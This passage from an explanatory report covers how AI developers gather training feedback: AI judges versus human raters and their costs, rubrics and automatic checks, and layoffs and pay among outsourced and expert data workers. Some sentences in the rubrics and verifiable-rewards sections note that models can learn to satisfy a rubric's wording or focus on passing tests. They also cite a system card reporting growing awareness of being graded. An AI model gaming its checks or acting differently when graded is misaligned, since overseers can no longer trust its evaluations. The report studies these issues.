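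For each comparison, PaLM 2 first explained the strengths and weaknesses of the two answers, then gave each a probability. Because language models can favour an answer for its position, the researchers repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. If an answer got 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its final label was 0.7.

Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the starting model, which had received no reinforcement learning:

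| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the summary to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred the helpful answer to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Considered the answer harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators also liked the two methods about equally. Both methods improved on the starting model, whose answers were harmless 64% of the time.

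PaLM 2 agreed with the original human choice on 78% of the summary pairs, while OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. However, Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident. Removing the difficult cases would make it easier for a human or an AI to agree with the recorded choice.

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting unseen human choices than those trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, for example, they predicted 67.8% correctly, compared with 76.0%. But the final chatbots were about equally popular. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful it is in training. Even with equal average scores, one chatbot could be better on some subjects and worse on others.

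### What 100,000 comparisons cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a human comparison from Google Cloud's 2023 rates for text classification. A rater had to read a post and two summaries, about 304 words in all. The rate was roughly $0.11 per 50 words, so each comparison would cost $0.67, and 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000.

An AI judge's price depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In the Google experiment, the prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61, and the judge ran twice because of the reversed order. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With the 2023 token counts, each comparison would cost:

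2 × (830 × $10 + 61 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $0.0227

| Source of the comparisons | Price of one | Price of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People, at 2023 rates | $0.67 | $67,000 |
| GPT-4, at 2023 rates | $0.057 | $5,700 |
| Claude Fable 5, at 2026 rates | $0.0227 | $2,270 |

By this estimate, people cost about 30 times as much as Fable 5. But the estimate omits the cost of having the judge process the prompt and its own explanation again before choosing, which would raise the AI bill to about $4,100. If Fable 5 wrote 1,000 tokens per explanation instead of 61, the bill would be about $11,700 even without that step.

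The price of human ratings also depends heavily on where raters live. At the $16 an hour the legal-evidence study paid, $0.67 buys about two and a half minutes of work. The same time would cost less than five cents at the $1.10 an hour that workers at Kenyan outsourcing firms earned in the International Labour Organization's 2022 survey. Wages for 100,000 comparisons would then be about $4,600, roughly the same as the AI bill, though the developer would also pay the outsourcing firm's overheads and profit. AI judges therefore save much more when they replace American raters than when they replace Kenyan ones.

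Paying people at the 2023 rate to recheck 5% of the AI judge's comparisons would cost $3,350, more than the original AI labels in the table. Liu and colleagues describe research on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a smaller amount of high-quality human data, which would use human work for training as well as for checking.

### AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

An AI judge can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a dataset of comparisons or a separate reward model. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge assigned probabilities to the scores from 1 to 10, and a program calculated the weighted average. If the judge gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average was 7.5. The program then converted the average to a scale from −1 to 1 and used it as the reward.

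In tests of this method, evaluators preferred the directly scored model's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a model trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. A reward model becomes less reliable as the trained model's answers change. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires running a large judge for every answer.

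A rubric specifies in advance what makes an answer good, while a single score from 1 to 10 leaves that to the judge. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for clear language. The AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would receive 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

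Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no automatic check can confirm the answer. They move much of the human work from judging individual answers to deciding what a good answer should contain. One rubric can be used to grade many attempts at the same question, whereas a human comparison covers only one pair of answers. But a rubric may omit something important, and a model can learn to satisfy its wording without giving a better answer.

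With verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's output, so no judge is needed. On a programming task, the model receives a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Maths problems can work the same way if a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. These checks can run millions of times and apply the same standard each time, which human raters can't do.

People, often with AI help, still have to create the problems and decide what the tests should cover. If the tests miss a bug, the model gets the same reward for faulty code as for correct code. Training can also encourage a model to focus on passing the check. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and varied among coding tasks. Automatic checks also can't determine whether a condolence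 message is tactful, so people or AI judges still have to score such answers.

### How developers describe their current mix

The newest models still learn partly from people's preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks the company gives data workers. The training data also included text generated by other models. The June card has nearly the same description, but neither card gives the number of workers or comparisons.

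Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that it aligns Claude by training it on AI-written documents consistent with Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), example answers to difficult questions, and a range of reinforcement learning tasks. The list doesn't include human preference comparisons, though some of the reinforcement learning rewards could depend on them.

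Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives a similarly broad description of the material used after the model's initial training, including instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google (2026) repeats the list in a training-data summary for Gemini. The list does not name AI feedback separately, but reinforcement learning data could include it.

These descriptions show that AI has not completely replaced human raters at Anthropic or Google. They do not show whether human feedback is still a large part of training, because they would be equally true if people supplied a thousand comparisons or a million. The 2022 *Constitutional AI* paper gave figures, which work out to 57% AI comparisons and 43% human ones, but there is no reason to assume that Anthropic has kept this ratio.

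### Workers who use chatbots

Some of the feedback that developers buy as human may also come from AI, because workers can paste their tasks into a chatbot. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise medical research had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text.

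More recent evidence shows that the problem is widespread, but not what share of workers use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who work with language data, and 44% had noticed language-model use in text they collected from crowd workers. This percentage isn't comparable with the 2023 estimate, because one suspicious answer in a large project would be enough for a researcher to say yes. Researchers may also have missed cases, particularly where workers edited the chatbot's text.

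To detect chatbot use, the researchers most often looked for distinctive writing styles and unusually fast answers. Among those who had found it, 93% had expected it, but half were unsure how to prevent it. The political science study disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots and poor-quality answers. Such measures slow cheating, but a worker can still photograph the screen or type the question into another device.

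Preference comparisons are harder to check than written answers because a click on "A" has no writing style to examine. Very fast responses can look suspicious, but a worker can wait before clicking. Agreement with other raters is also a poor test, since a chatbot may agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. The Brazilian workers who used ChatGPT to classify posts for Meta had a similar task, since the client received only a category.

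A developer that uses an AI judge knows which model it is running and what instructions it gave. When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer has neither piece of information and still pays the rate for human work.

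## Have outsourced jobs been lost, and is automation the cause?

Thousands of data workers have lost jobs or access to paid tasks since 2023. In the best-documented Kenyan cases, a client or a platform left, and nobody has shown that AI took over the work. The evidence for automation is stronger in content moderation at Meta and TikTok, though Meta was also cutting costs and TikTok was moving teams between countries.

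The figures below mix employees, contractors and freelance accounts, so they don't add up to a meaningful total.

| Case | Reported losses | Stated reason | Evidence for automation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, moderation for Meta, 2023 | About 200 jobs | Sama chose to focus on labelling | None published | Work moved to another firm; alleged retaliation against organisers |
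| Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, 2024 | Thousands of accounts | None at first; later a smaller footprint and rule-breaking | None published | Platform moved work to other countries |
| Appen, work for Google, 2024 | At least 2,000 workers affected, according to a union | Efficiency of Google's suppliers | None published | Work moved to other suppliers |
| TikTok moderators, from 2024 | About 500 jobs in Malaysia, hundreds in the UK | Better technology and fewer sites | TikTok's own statements | Relocation; alleged union-busting |
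| Scale AI, 2025 | 200 employees and 500 contractors | Expansion that went too fast | None published | Customers left after Meta's investment |
| Sama, annotation for Meta, 2026 | 1,108 jobs | Sama's "standards", according to Meta | None for this contract | Privacy scandal; workers speaking out; legal risk |
| Meta's outside moderators, 2026 | No published total | AI performs better | AI took over about half of human review requests | Cost-cutting; work moved in-house |

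### The end of Sama's work for Meta

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and the contract brought in about 1,500 employees. Within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms, according to *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). Sama gave up moderation in January 2023 and cut around 200 staff, leaving several without work permits. It kept its labelling business, including the work for Meta.

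By 2026 that work included labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to teach Meta's AI to interpret what a wearer sees. Workers also read transcripts of people's conversations with the AI and checked whether it had answered adequately, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Some of the workers were therefore raters, although the BBC does not mention preference comparisons.

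In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers published accounts from workers who had seen footage of people wearing Meta's glasses while using the toilet and having sex. Meta paused its work with Sama in March and then ended the contract. It later said it had paused the work to look into the claims. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama issued redundancy notices on April 16 to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of them assigned to the Meta programme. Sama said it had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work.

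Meta and Sama disagree about the reason. Meta told the BBC that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met them and that nobody had notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who is suing over Sama's earlier moderation work, believed Meta wanted to stop workers from revealing that people sometimes review the footage. He called Meta's standards "standards of secrecy". Meta did not address that allegation.

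The UK's data protection authority wrote to Meta about the Swedish report, and its Kenyan counterpart confirmed on March 31 that it was investigating. HapaKenya (2026) describes speculation that Meta left to escape this regulatory pressure.

The scandal is the most likely reason the contract ended. The contract had continued through years of criticism of Sama, then ended less than two months after the newspapers published. But the timing fits several motives equally well. Meta could have objected to how Sama handled private footage, to its workers talking to journalists, or to the attention from regulators.

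WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) instead links the layoffs to automation and to Meta's use of cheaper providers. Its argument rests on Meta's strategy for content moderation, work that Sama had given up three years earlier. Meta announced in March, four weeks before the redundancies, that AI would reduce its reliance on outside vendors, but that announcement also concerned moderation and did not cover the labelling of smart-glasses footage.

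Automation could still have played a smaller part. If pre-labelling had already reduced the number of annotators Meta needed, Sama would have been easier to drop once the scandal broke. Tech-ish asked after the layoffs whether the work was going to automation, another provider or another country. Neither Meta nor Sama appears to have published the work volumes needed to answer this.

### Sama's liquidation

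In April, Sama planned to continue annotating data and evaluating models for other clients, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. WeeTracker lists Google, Microsoft, General Motors and Ford among Sama's clients, but describes Meta as the largest by far.

Seven months later, Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets. In a letter to creditors, it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). The best-known claims come from former Facebook moderators. One group of 185 is seeking $1.6 billion from Sama and Meta, or about $8.6 million each, though a court could award far less or nothing. Even so, a claim this large can drain a company through legal fees and make lenders and clients nervous.

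The lawsuits alone can't easily explain the timing, because Sama had been fighting them for years and went into liquidation only after losing Meta, its biggest client. Sama might have been able to keep paying its lawyers if Meta had stayed, and it might have had time to replace Meta if it hadn't been facing the lawsuits. Sama also had a reason to emphasise the lawsuits, since this blamed its former workers' claims instead of its dependence on one customer.

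The 1,108 redundancies do not include anyone who stayed on to work for Sama's other clients and lost their job in the liquidation. Some of that work may have moved to other firms, since Sama's closure did not end Google's and Ford's need for labelled data.

### Remotasks, Appen and Scale AI

Scale AI's Remotasks platform left Kenya much more abruptly. Wanga (2024) reported in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* that the platform told users by email it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from March 8, 2024, and gave no reason. It cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan the same month, according to Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Okinyi (2024), who had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, writes in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts in African countries were closed, and treats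 the closures as discrimination based on where people live.

The parent company later told AFP that it had reduced its operations in Kenya, but that it had closed labellers' accounts for breaking its rules. Rule-breaking could explain some of the closures, but it would not explain an email that ended work for a whole location, or the simultaneous withdrawal from three countries. The company said it had paid for all completed tasks, while workers said it still owed them money. Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering legal action.

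Remotasks' withdrawal from selected countries looks more like a decision about where to buy labour than a result of automation. If AI had removed a type of task, workers doing it elsewhere should have lost it as well. Automation is still a possible cause, particularly if Remotasks had sent its simplest tasks to the countries it left.

A supplier's losses can be a misleading measure of automation, as Google's split from Appen shows. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) told investors that Google would end its contract after a "strategic review", of which Appen had no warning, and that all projects would stop by March 19. Google had brought in $82.8 million of Appen's revenue in 2023 at a gross margin of 26%, which implies direct costs of about $61 million. Search Engine Journal's *Google Terminates Contract With Appen For Search Quality Raters* (2024) gives 26% as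 Google's share of Appen's revenue, apparently mistaking the margin for the share. IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* puts the share at about a third.

Google said it was reviewing its suppliers to make its vendor operations more efficient. The Alphabet Workers Union warned that the decision would affect at least 2,000 subcontracted workers. Some of Appen's workers had helped train Gemini, and many others judged the quality of search results. Within a week of Google's notice to Appen, Search Engine Journal found new listings for search quality raters. The listings suggest that other suppliers took over at least part of the work, but they don't show how many jobs survived or whether the same people got them.

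In July 2025, a month after Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Scale dismissed 200 employees, about 14% of its staff. It also stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). In a memo quoted by The American Bazaar, interim chief executive Jason Droege wrote that Scale had expanded its generative AI business "too quickly". He also hoped to win back customers that had reduced their work with the company.

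Those customers may have been reluctant to share their training plans with a supplier that Meta now partly owned. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) mentions reports that Scale had been losing customers since the deal. If they took their projects to competitors, the industry may have lost fewer jobs than Scale did. Developers were also hiring more specialists by this time, so the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones.

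### Moderators at TikTok and Meta

TikTok linked its cuts to technology more directly. In October 2024, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) obtained an email proposing redundancies in the company's UK moderation teams. According to the email, the changes would help TikTok "further leverage advanced technology for greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". TikTok also laid off about 500 people in Malaysia, mostly from its content management teams, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators*, which cites Reuters.

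TikTok said its automated systems made 80% of removals of rule-breaking content. This figure alone is weak evidence that jobs were lost. It would show that automation was spreading only if it were higher than in earlier years, and people could still be reviewing a growing number of uncertain cases and appeals. It also excludes moderators' work on posts that turn out to be acceptable.

TikTok was also moving work. In another round of UK cuts, it said it was "concentrating operations in fewer locations", according to Vox Markets. MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs in latest global restructuring* describes a plan to centralise part of the workforce in key hubs. The Communication Workers Union pointed out that TikTok had announced the UK layoffs a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition, and alleged union-busting. All three explanations could be partly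 true. Software may have let TikTok manage with fewer moderators, while labour costs or the union vote may have influenced which ones it dismissed.

Many of these moderators were TikTok's own employees, so their cases are only indirect evidence about outsourcing. Meta's plans affect outside firms more directly. In March it announced that it would rely less on vendors and focus on "strengthening our internal systems and workforce", as quoted in The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta's own employees might therefore take over some of the vendors' work.

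The best evidence that AI has displaced outsourced work is a Financial Times report that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. The report describes a change in who does a particular task, whereas most of the other cases show only that a contract ended. According to 凤凰网科技, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the plans, who also expected savings of billions of dollars a year.

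Savings that large would have to come mostly from suppliers' fees and overheads, or from reviewers in richer countries, rather than from wages like those in Nairobi. At the $230 a month that one of Sama's workers earned working on Meta's AI systems, $1 billion would pay about 360,000 people for a year. If the estimate is right, Meta may have a stronger financial reason to automate moderators' work in Dublin or Texas than in Kenya, although nobody has published the job losses by country.

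Even a company that cuts jobs because of AI may be acting on a forecast of what AI will do. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) describes a Meta project that explored cutting some of the company's teams by up to 60%. Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had expected. Dupré reports that Meta employees complained in November about "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Some of the work in such teams may go undone or take longer, so a fall in headcount does not prove that a model has successfully replaced anyone.

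### How the courts affect where work goes

Outsourcing gives technology companies some distance from the people who work on their products, but Kenya's courts have reduced it. In 2023, former moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the outsourcing firm that took over the moderation contract. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them for organising and had never issued a redundancy notice, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also alleged that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, had told its recruiters to avoid former Sama staff. Sama did issue a formal redundancy notice in 2026.

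Meta argued that the moderators could not sue it in Kenya, but the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal as "devoid of merit". The ruling allowed the case to proceed in Kenya and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. It appears to date from September 2024, about 19 months before the redundancies of April 2026, although WeeTracker places it a few weeks before them. If the earlier date is right, the ruling is a weak explanation for when Meta left.

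The ruling could still affect where companies send work. A client that can be sued over how its supplier treats workers has to count that risk as part of the cost of Kenyan labour. It might respond by supervising its suppliers more closely or choosing a country where workers are less likely to sue. Tech-ish says Meta's moderation reportedly moved to Accra, Ghana, through the outsourcing firm Teleperformance. This shows the work can move between countries, but it doesn't establish that the lawsuits were the reason.

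Legal experts cited by HapaKenya expected the existing cases against Meta to continue after it ended its contract with Sama. Leaving Kenya could limit Meta's exposure to future claims, but the company would still have to defend itself against the 185 moderators' claims.

Kenyan redundancy law mostly affects the outsourcing firm, because Meta wasn't the workers' legal employer. Section 40 of the Employment Act requires an employer to notify workers and the authorities, and to pay at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. If a month counts as 30 days, someone earning $230 a month who had worked for three full years would receive about $345. The total for 1,108 such workers would be roughly $380,000, a small cost for a company the size of Meta.

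*Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reported in July that a more recent court decision had raised the standard employers must meet to justify layoffs. The decision may not protect workers at a firm in Sama's position, because an outsourcing firm that has just lost its main contract can give a more concrete reason than restructuring. It could matter more to employees whose firm keeps its clients but replaces some staff with software.

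Freelancers have even less protection. Remotasks could end its work in Kenya with an email because its workers were independent contractors. Stronger rules for employees could encourage companies to use more contractors, unless the law also covers platform work.

### Separating automation from contract loss

The number of people working at one site depends on five things:

workers at the site = V × h × t × s / H

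The client needs V items reviewed or labelled each month, and people handle a share h of them. A person spends t hours on each item. The client sends a share s of the human work to this site, and each worker works H hours a month.

Suppose a platform checks 12 million posts a month and people handle 20% of them, taking one minute each. This comes to 40,000 hours of work, which requires 250 moderators working 160 hours a month. A site in Nairobi that receives 40% of the work would employ 100 of them.

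If AI then takes over half of the human reviews, h falls from 20% to 10%. The Nairobi site needs only 50 people, and the platform needs 125 in total. If the client instead moves half of Nairobi's share to Accra, s falls from 40% to 20%. The Nairobi site again needs 50 people, but the platform still needs 250. Nairobi loses the same number of jobs either way, so a layoff notice there isn't enough to tell which change caused it.

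Pre-labelling would reduce the time workers spend on each item. It could also increase the number of items to label, since cheaper labels might encourage a developer to order more. A company could then automate much of the work without reducing its total workforce.

To separate these effects, researchers would need monthly figures from clients and suppliers for each task. The most useful would be the number of items, the share handled by people, the time spent per item, and the sites that received the work. For Sama, they would also need to know what happened to the smart-glasses footage after March 2026. If another firm began labelling a similar amount, the jobs moved. If Meta still processed the footage but with far fewer human hours, automation would be the better explanation. If Meta stopped using the footage, neither relocation nor automation would explain the lost jobs.

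Comparing job cuts by language could also help show whether automation caused them. Meta's employees have said that its AI moderation struggles more outside English, so automation should eliminate English-language jobs first, while a cancelled contract should end work in every language at the same site on the same day. The comparison would be especially informative in Nairobi, where outsourcing firms have hired moderators from several African countries.

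National employment figures are much too broad to show whether outsourced jobs have been lost. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* puts the number of people working through platforms at 1.5 million in Kenya and about 12 million in India, counting all kinds of platform work. Sama's 1,108 redundancies equal less than 0.1% of the Kenyan figure, which may not include Sama's employees.

Narrower estimates have problems too. The matching totals for India's annotators in 2020 and 2024 predate the cuts of 2025 and 2026, and the higher estimate for rural India probably uses a different definition. Without repeated counts by the same method, job losses in one Indian town and gains in another could both go unnoticed.

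Headcounts can also miss a loss of work. The Kenyan moderators who told AlgorithmWatch about their unpaid months "on the bench" would still count as employees on a company's staff list. Data on hours worked and wages paid would show the loss sooner.

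## Who is being hired to give feedback now?

AI developers increasingly pay people with degrees and professional experience to write and grade training material. Lawyers, doctors, physicists and screenwriters do this work as freelancers, usually through expert marketplaces, and earn from under $20 to several hundred dollars an hour. Fewer than one in five advertised jobs is open to applicants worldwide, and nobody seems to know how many data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines have got one.

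### Why developers turned to specialists

Early chatbots made mistakes that most educated people could catch. For example, a rater could learn from a quick search that Jacob Zuma was no longer South Africa's president. Now that models do routine tasks well, a non-specialist often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose two fluent answers explain how a company should treat a foreign tax payment, and one relies on a repealed rule. A rater without tax training might guess, which gives the reward model no useful information. The rater might also choose the answer that reads better, training the model to reward good prose.

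*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a Verge feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that the industry became concerned around the start of 2025 that training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because code could be checked automatically. Developers began creating similar tests for fields such as finance and advertising, and paid professionals to specify what a good answer must contain.

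Much of the resulting work is writing. One person writes a prompt and a rubric for it, and another writes the ideal answer, called a "golden output". Someone may also write out every step towards that answer as if it were the chatbot's own reasoning. Developers sometimes want only "stumpers", prompts that their current model gets wrong. In the most elaborate projects, teams of consultants or bankers create the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company, and another team writes tasks that a model fails when working with those materials.

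Writing a prompt with its ideal answer and rubric can take several hours. The starting rate in one advert for copywriters is $45 an hour. At that rate, four hours of work cost $180, as much as about 270 preference comparisons at the 2023 rate of $0.67 each. But the developer can reuse the rubric to grade many attempts at the prompt.

### The companies that recruit them

Mercor was founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using an AI system to interview applicants. It began supplying experts to AI developers in 2024 and 2025, according to Contrary Research. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The Information took these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises them in Chinese.

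Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $409 million over those six months. The company says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That averages about $525 per person per week, or ten and a half hours' work at $50 an hour. This suggests that a typical contractor earns something closer to side-job income than a full-time salary, though the estimate is rough because the number of workers may have changed and some earn far more than others.

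Surge AI, which had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, may be larger, but no comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public. Other main competitors include Scale AI, which runs the Outlier platform, and Turing. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes all four as recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some of whom earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

| Company | Reported number of workers | People it recruits or advertises | Examples of hourly pay |
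|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 30,000 in a week | Lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates | $16 for tagging videos, $50–60 for graduate "generalists", $150 for poets |
| Surge AI | More than 1 million contracted by 2025 | Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and platinum recording artists | $300 in law, medicine and finance |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 people with degrees | "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates" | No current figure found |
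| Turing | No current figure found | Bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors | No separate figure found |

Mercor's worker figure counts people active in a week, Surge's counts everyone it has contracted with, and Scale's describes its workers' education. None of these figures shows how many people judge model answers.

The rate for poets comes from *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour and physicists $170 in October. A few people earn more, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

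Such rates are unusual. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects adverts from the platforms' job boards, put the median at $50 an hour on December 5, with typical rates between $35 and $150. Professional credentials don't guarantee high pay either. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median of $300 at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners. The site earns referral fees, and advertised rates don't account for the unpaid hours people spend waiting or applying.

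### From general tutors to specialists at xAI

Elon Musk's xAI hired many of its data workers directly and called them AI tutors. On September 12, 2025, it dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on the team that labelled and explained data for its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited Business Insider. xAI had tested its tutors the night before, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI wrote in its email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The dismissed tutors lost access to company systems at once, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or November 30.

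xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. In March 2026 it was looking for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts to teach Grok about distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It also recruited accountants, scientists and comedians.

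Less than nine months after the layoffs, xAI paused hiring for the specialists too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The company may have had enough data, wanted to cut costs, or decided to copy rivals that rely on outside contractors. It may also have automated the work, but a hiring pause alone is weak evidence of that.

### The dispute over Gemini's raters

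Skilled raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic have tried to improve their pay by organising. Some of them, known as "super-raters", work on Google's AI products, including Gemini. In February 2025 a task lead named Levario circulated an Alphabet Workers Union survey about pay and benefits. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on workers' online "social spaces". Fortune (2025) reported that an organiser had been dismissed and that a labour complaint accused the firm of illegally silencing discussion of pay. The union argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, should make its suppliers respect workers' rights.

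In April, GlobalLogic workers published a letter demanding more equal pay and more job security. The Nation (2025) quotes an organiser's estimate that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers, divided among seven to ten contractors. Google does not publish the number. Splitting the work among so many firms would make it harder for raters to compare pay or bargain together.

It is also unclear whether Google would have to negotiate with them. In April 2026 the US labour board ruled that Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts, and that Google had illegally refused to bargain with their union. Google can challenge the decision in court (Bloomberg Law, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). The ruling doesn't cover GlobalLogic, but if it stands, Gemini's raters would have a stronger case for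 bargaining with Google directly.

### Falling pay at Mercor

In late 2025 around 5,000 Mercor contractors were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. One was a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work, which she blamed on generative AI. In early November Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", then invited the workers to a new one. It was the same job, but paid $16 an hour. Dzieza notes that this was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue.

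Tagging videos is ordinary labelling, so this cut is weak evidence of what is happening to the price of legal or medical expertise. Dzieza's other interviews are better evidence. Nearly all of those interviewees said that pay fell, deadlines tightened or demands grew as their projects continued. One rubric writer moved to a nearly identical project that paid $8 an hour less and required her to stump the model as well. A retail specialist's target time for a task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

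A shorter time target can reduce pay without changing the advertised rate. Someone who is paid $50 an hour for three and a half hours but needs five to finish effectively earns $35 an hour. A former television writer told Dzieza that when he ran over, he switched off the time-tracking software and worked for free because he feared being fired.

People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The $400 offers to lawyers also came almost a year after the Meta pay cut. Pay may be falling within projects while people with newly scarce skills still earn high rates. No public data seems to track pay for the same specialist job over time.

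The way developers buy data contributes to these cuts. After trying one batch, a developer revises its instructions and asks for something slightly different. If the revised tasks take longer than the supplier estimated, the supplier may cut pay or push people to work faster. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors remained its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to 44% by 2030. Mercor attributes the forecast to growth and a different mix of business, so it doesn't necessarily imply lower hourly rates.

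Most of these workers are independent contractors, without overtime or paid leave. Three class actions filed in the six months to March 2026 accused Mercor of wrongly denying workers employee status. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits.

### Who gets in, and who is left out

The new workers are highly educated, but many are short of money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism cites a study in which 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance, such as food stamps. One woman with an Ivy League doctorate was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job paying $55 an hour.

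Even "generalist" roles now often require a degree. In the advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour and asks for current or recent master's study, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" plus two to three years' experience. Applicants must also own a Mac, which the tasks may require, but this excludes people who can't afford one. A recruiting email quoted in Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) describes Mercor's generalists as people who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' reasoning.

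Some jobs call for cultural knowledge instead of academic expertise. Dzieza found an advert for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor", a subject an American is more likely to know well than someone in Manila.

The marketplaces don't seem to publish their contractors' nationality, sex, age, family income or first language. Scale's 700,000 graduates could live mostly in the United States or mostly abroad. OpenAI's 2022 survey had only 19 respondents, yet it gave more demographic detail than these companies do. Without such data, the new pool can be compared with the old one only on education, and only loosely, because most of the American raters Anthropic used in 2022 already had degrees.

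### Access from Kenya, India and the Philippines

The International Labour Organization's 2022 survey suggests that many data workers in Kenya and India have enough education for at least some of these jobs. They would also earn far more, since four hours at $50 an hour would match the roughly $200 a month that men in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey earned from their main platform or employer.

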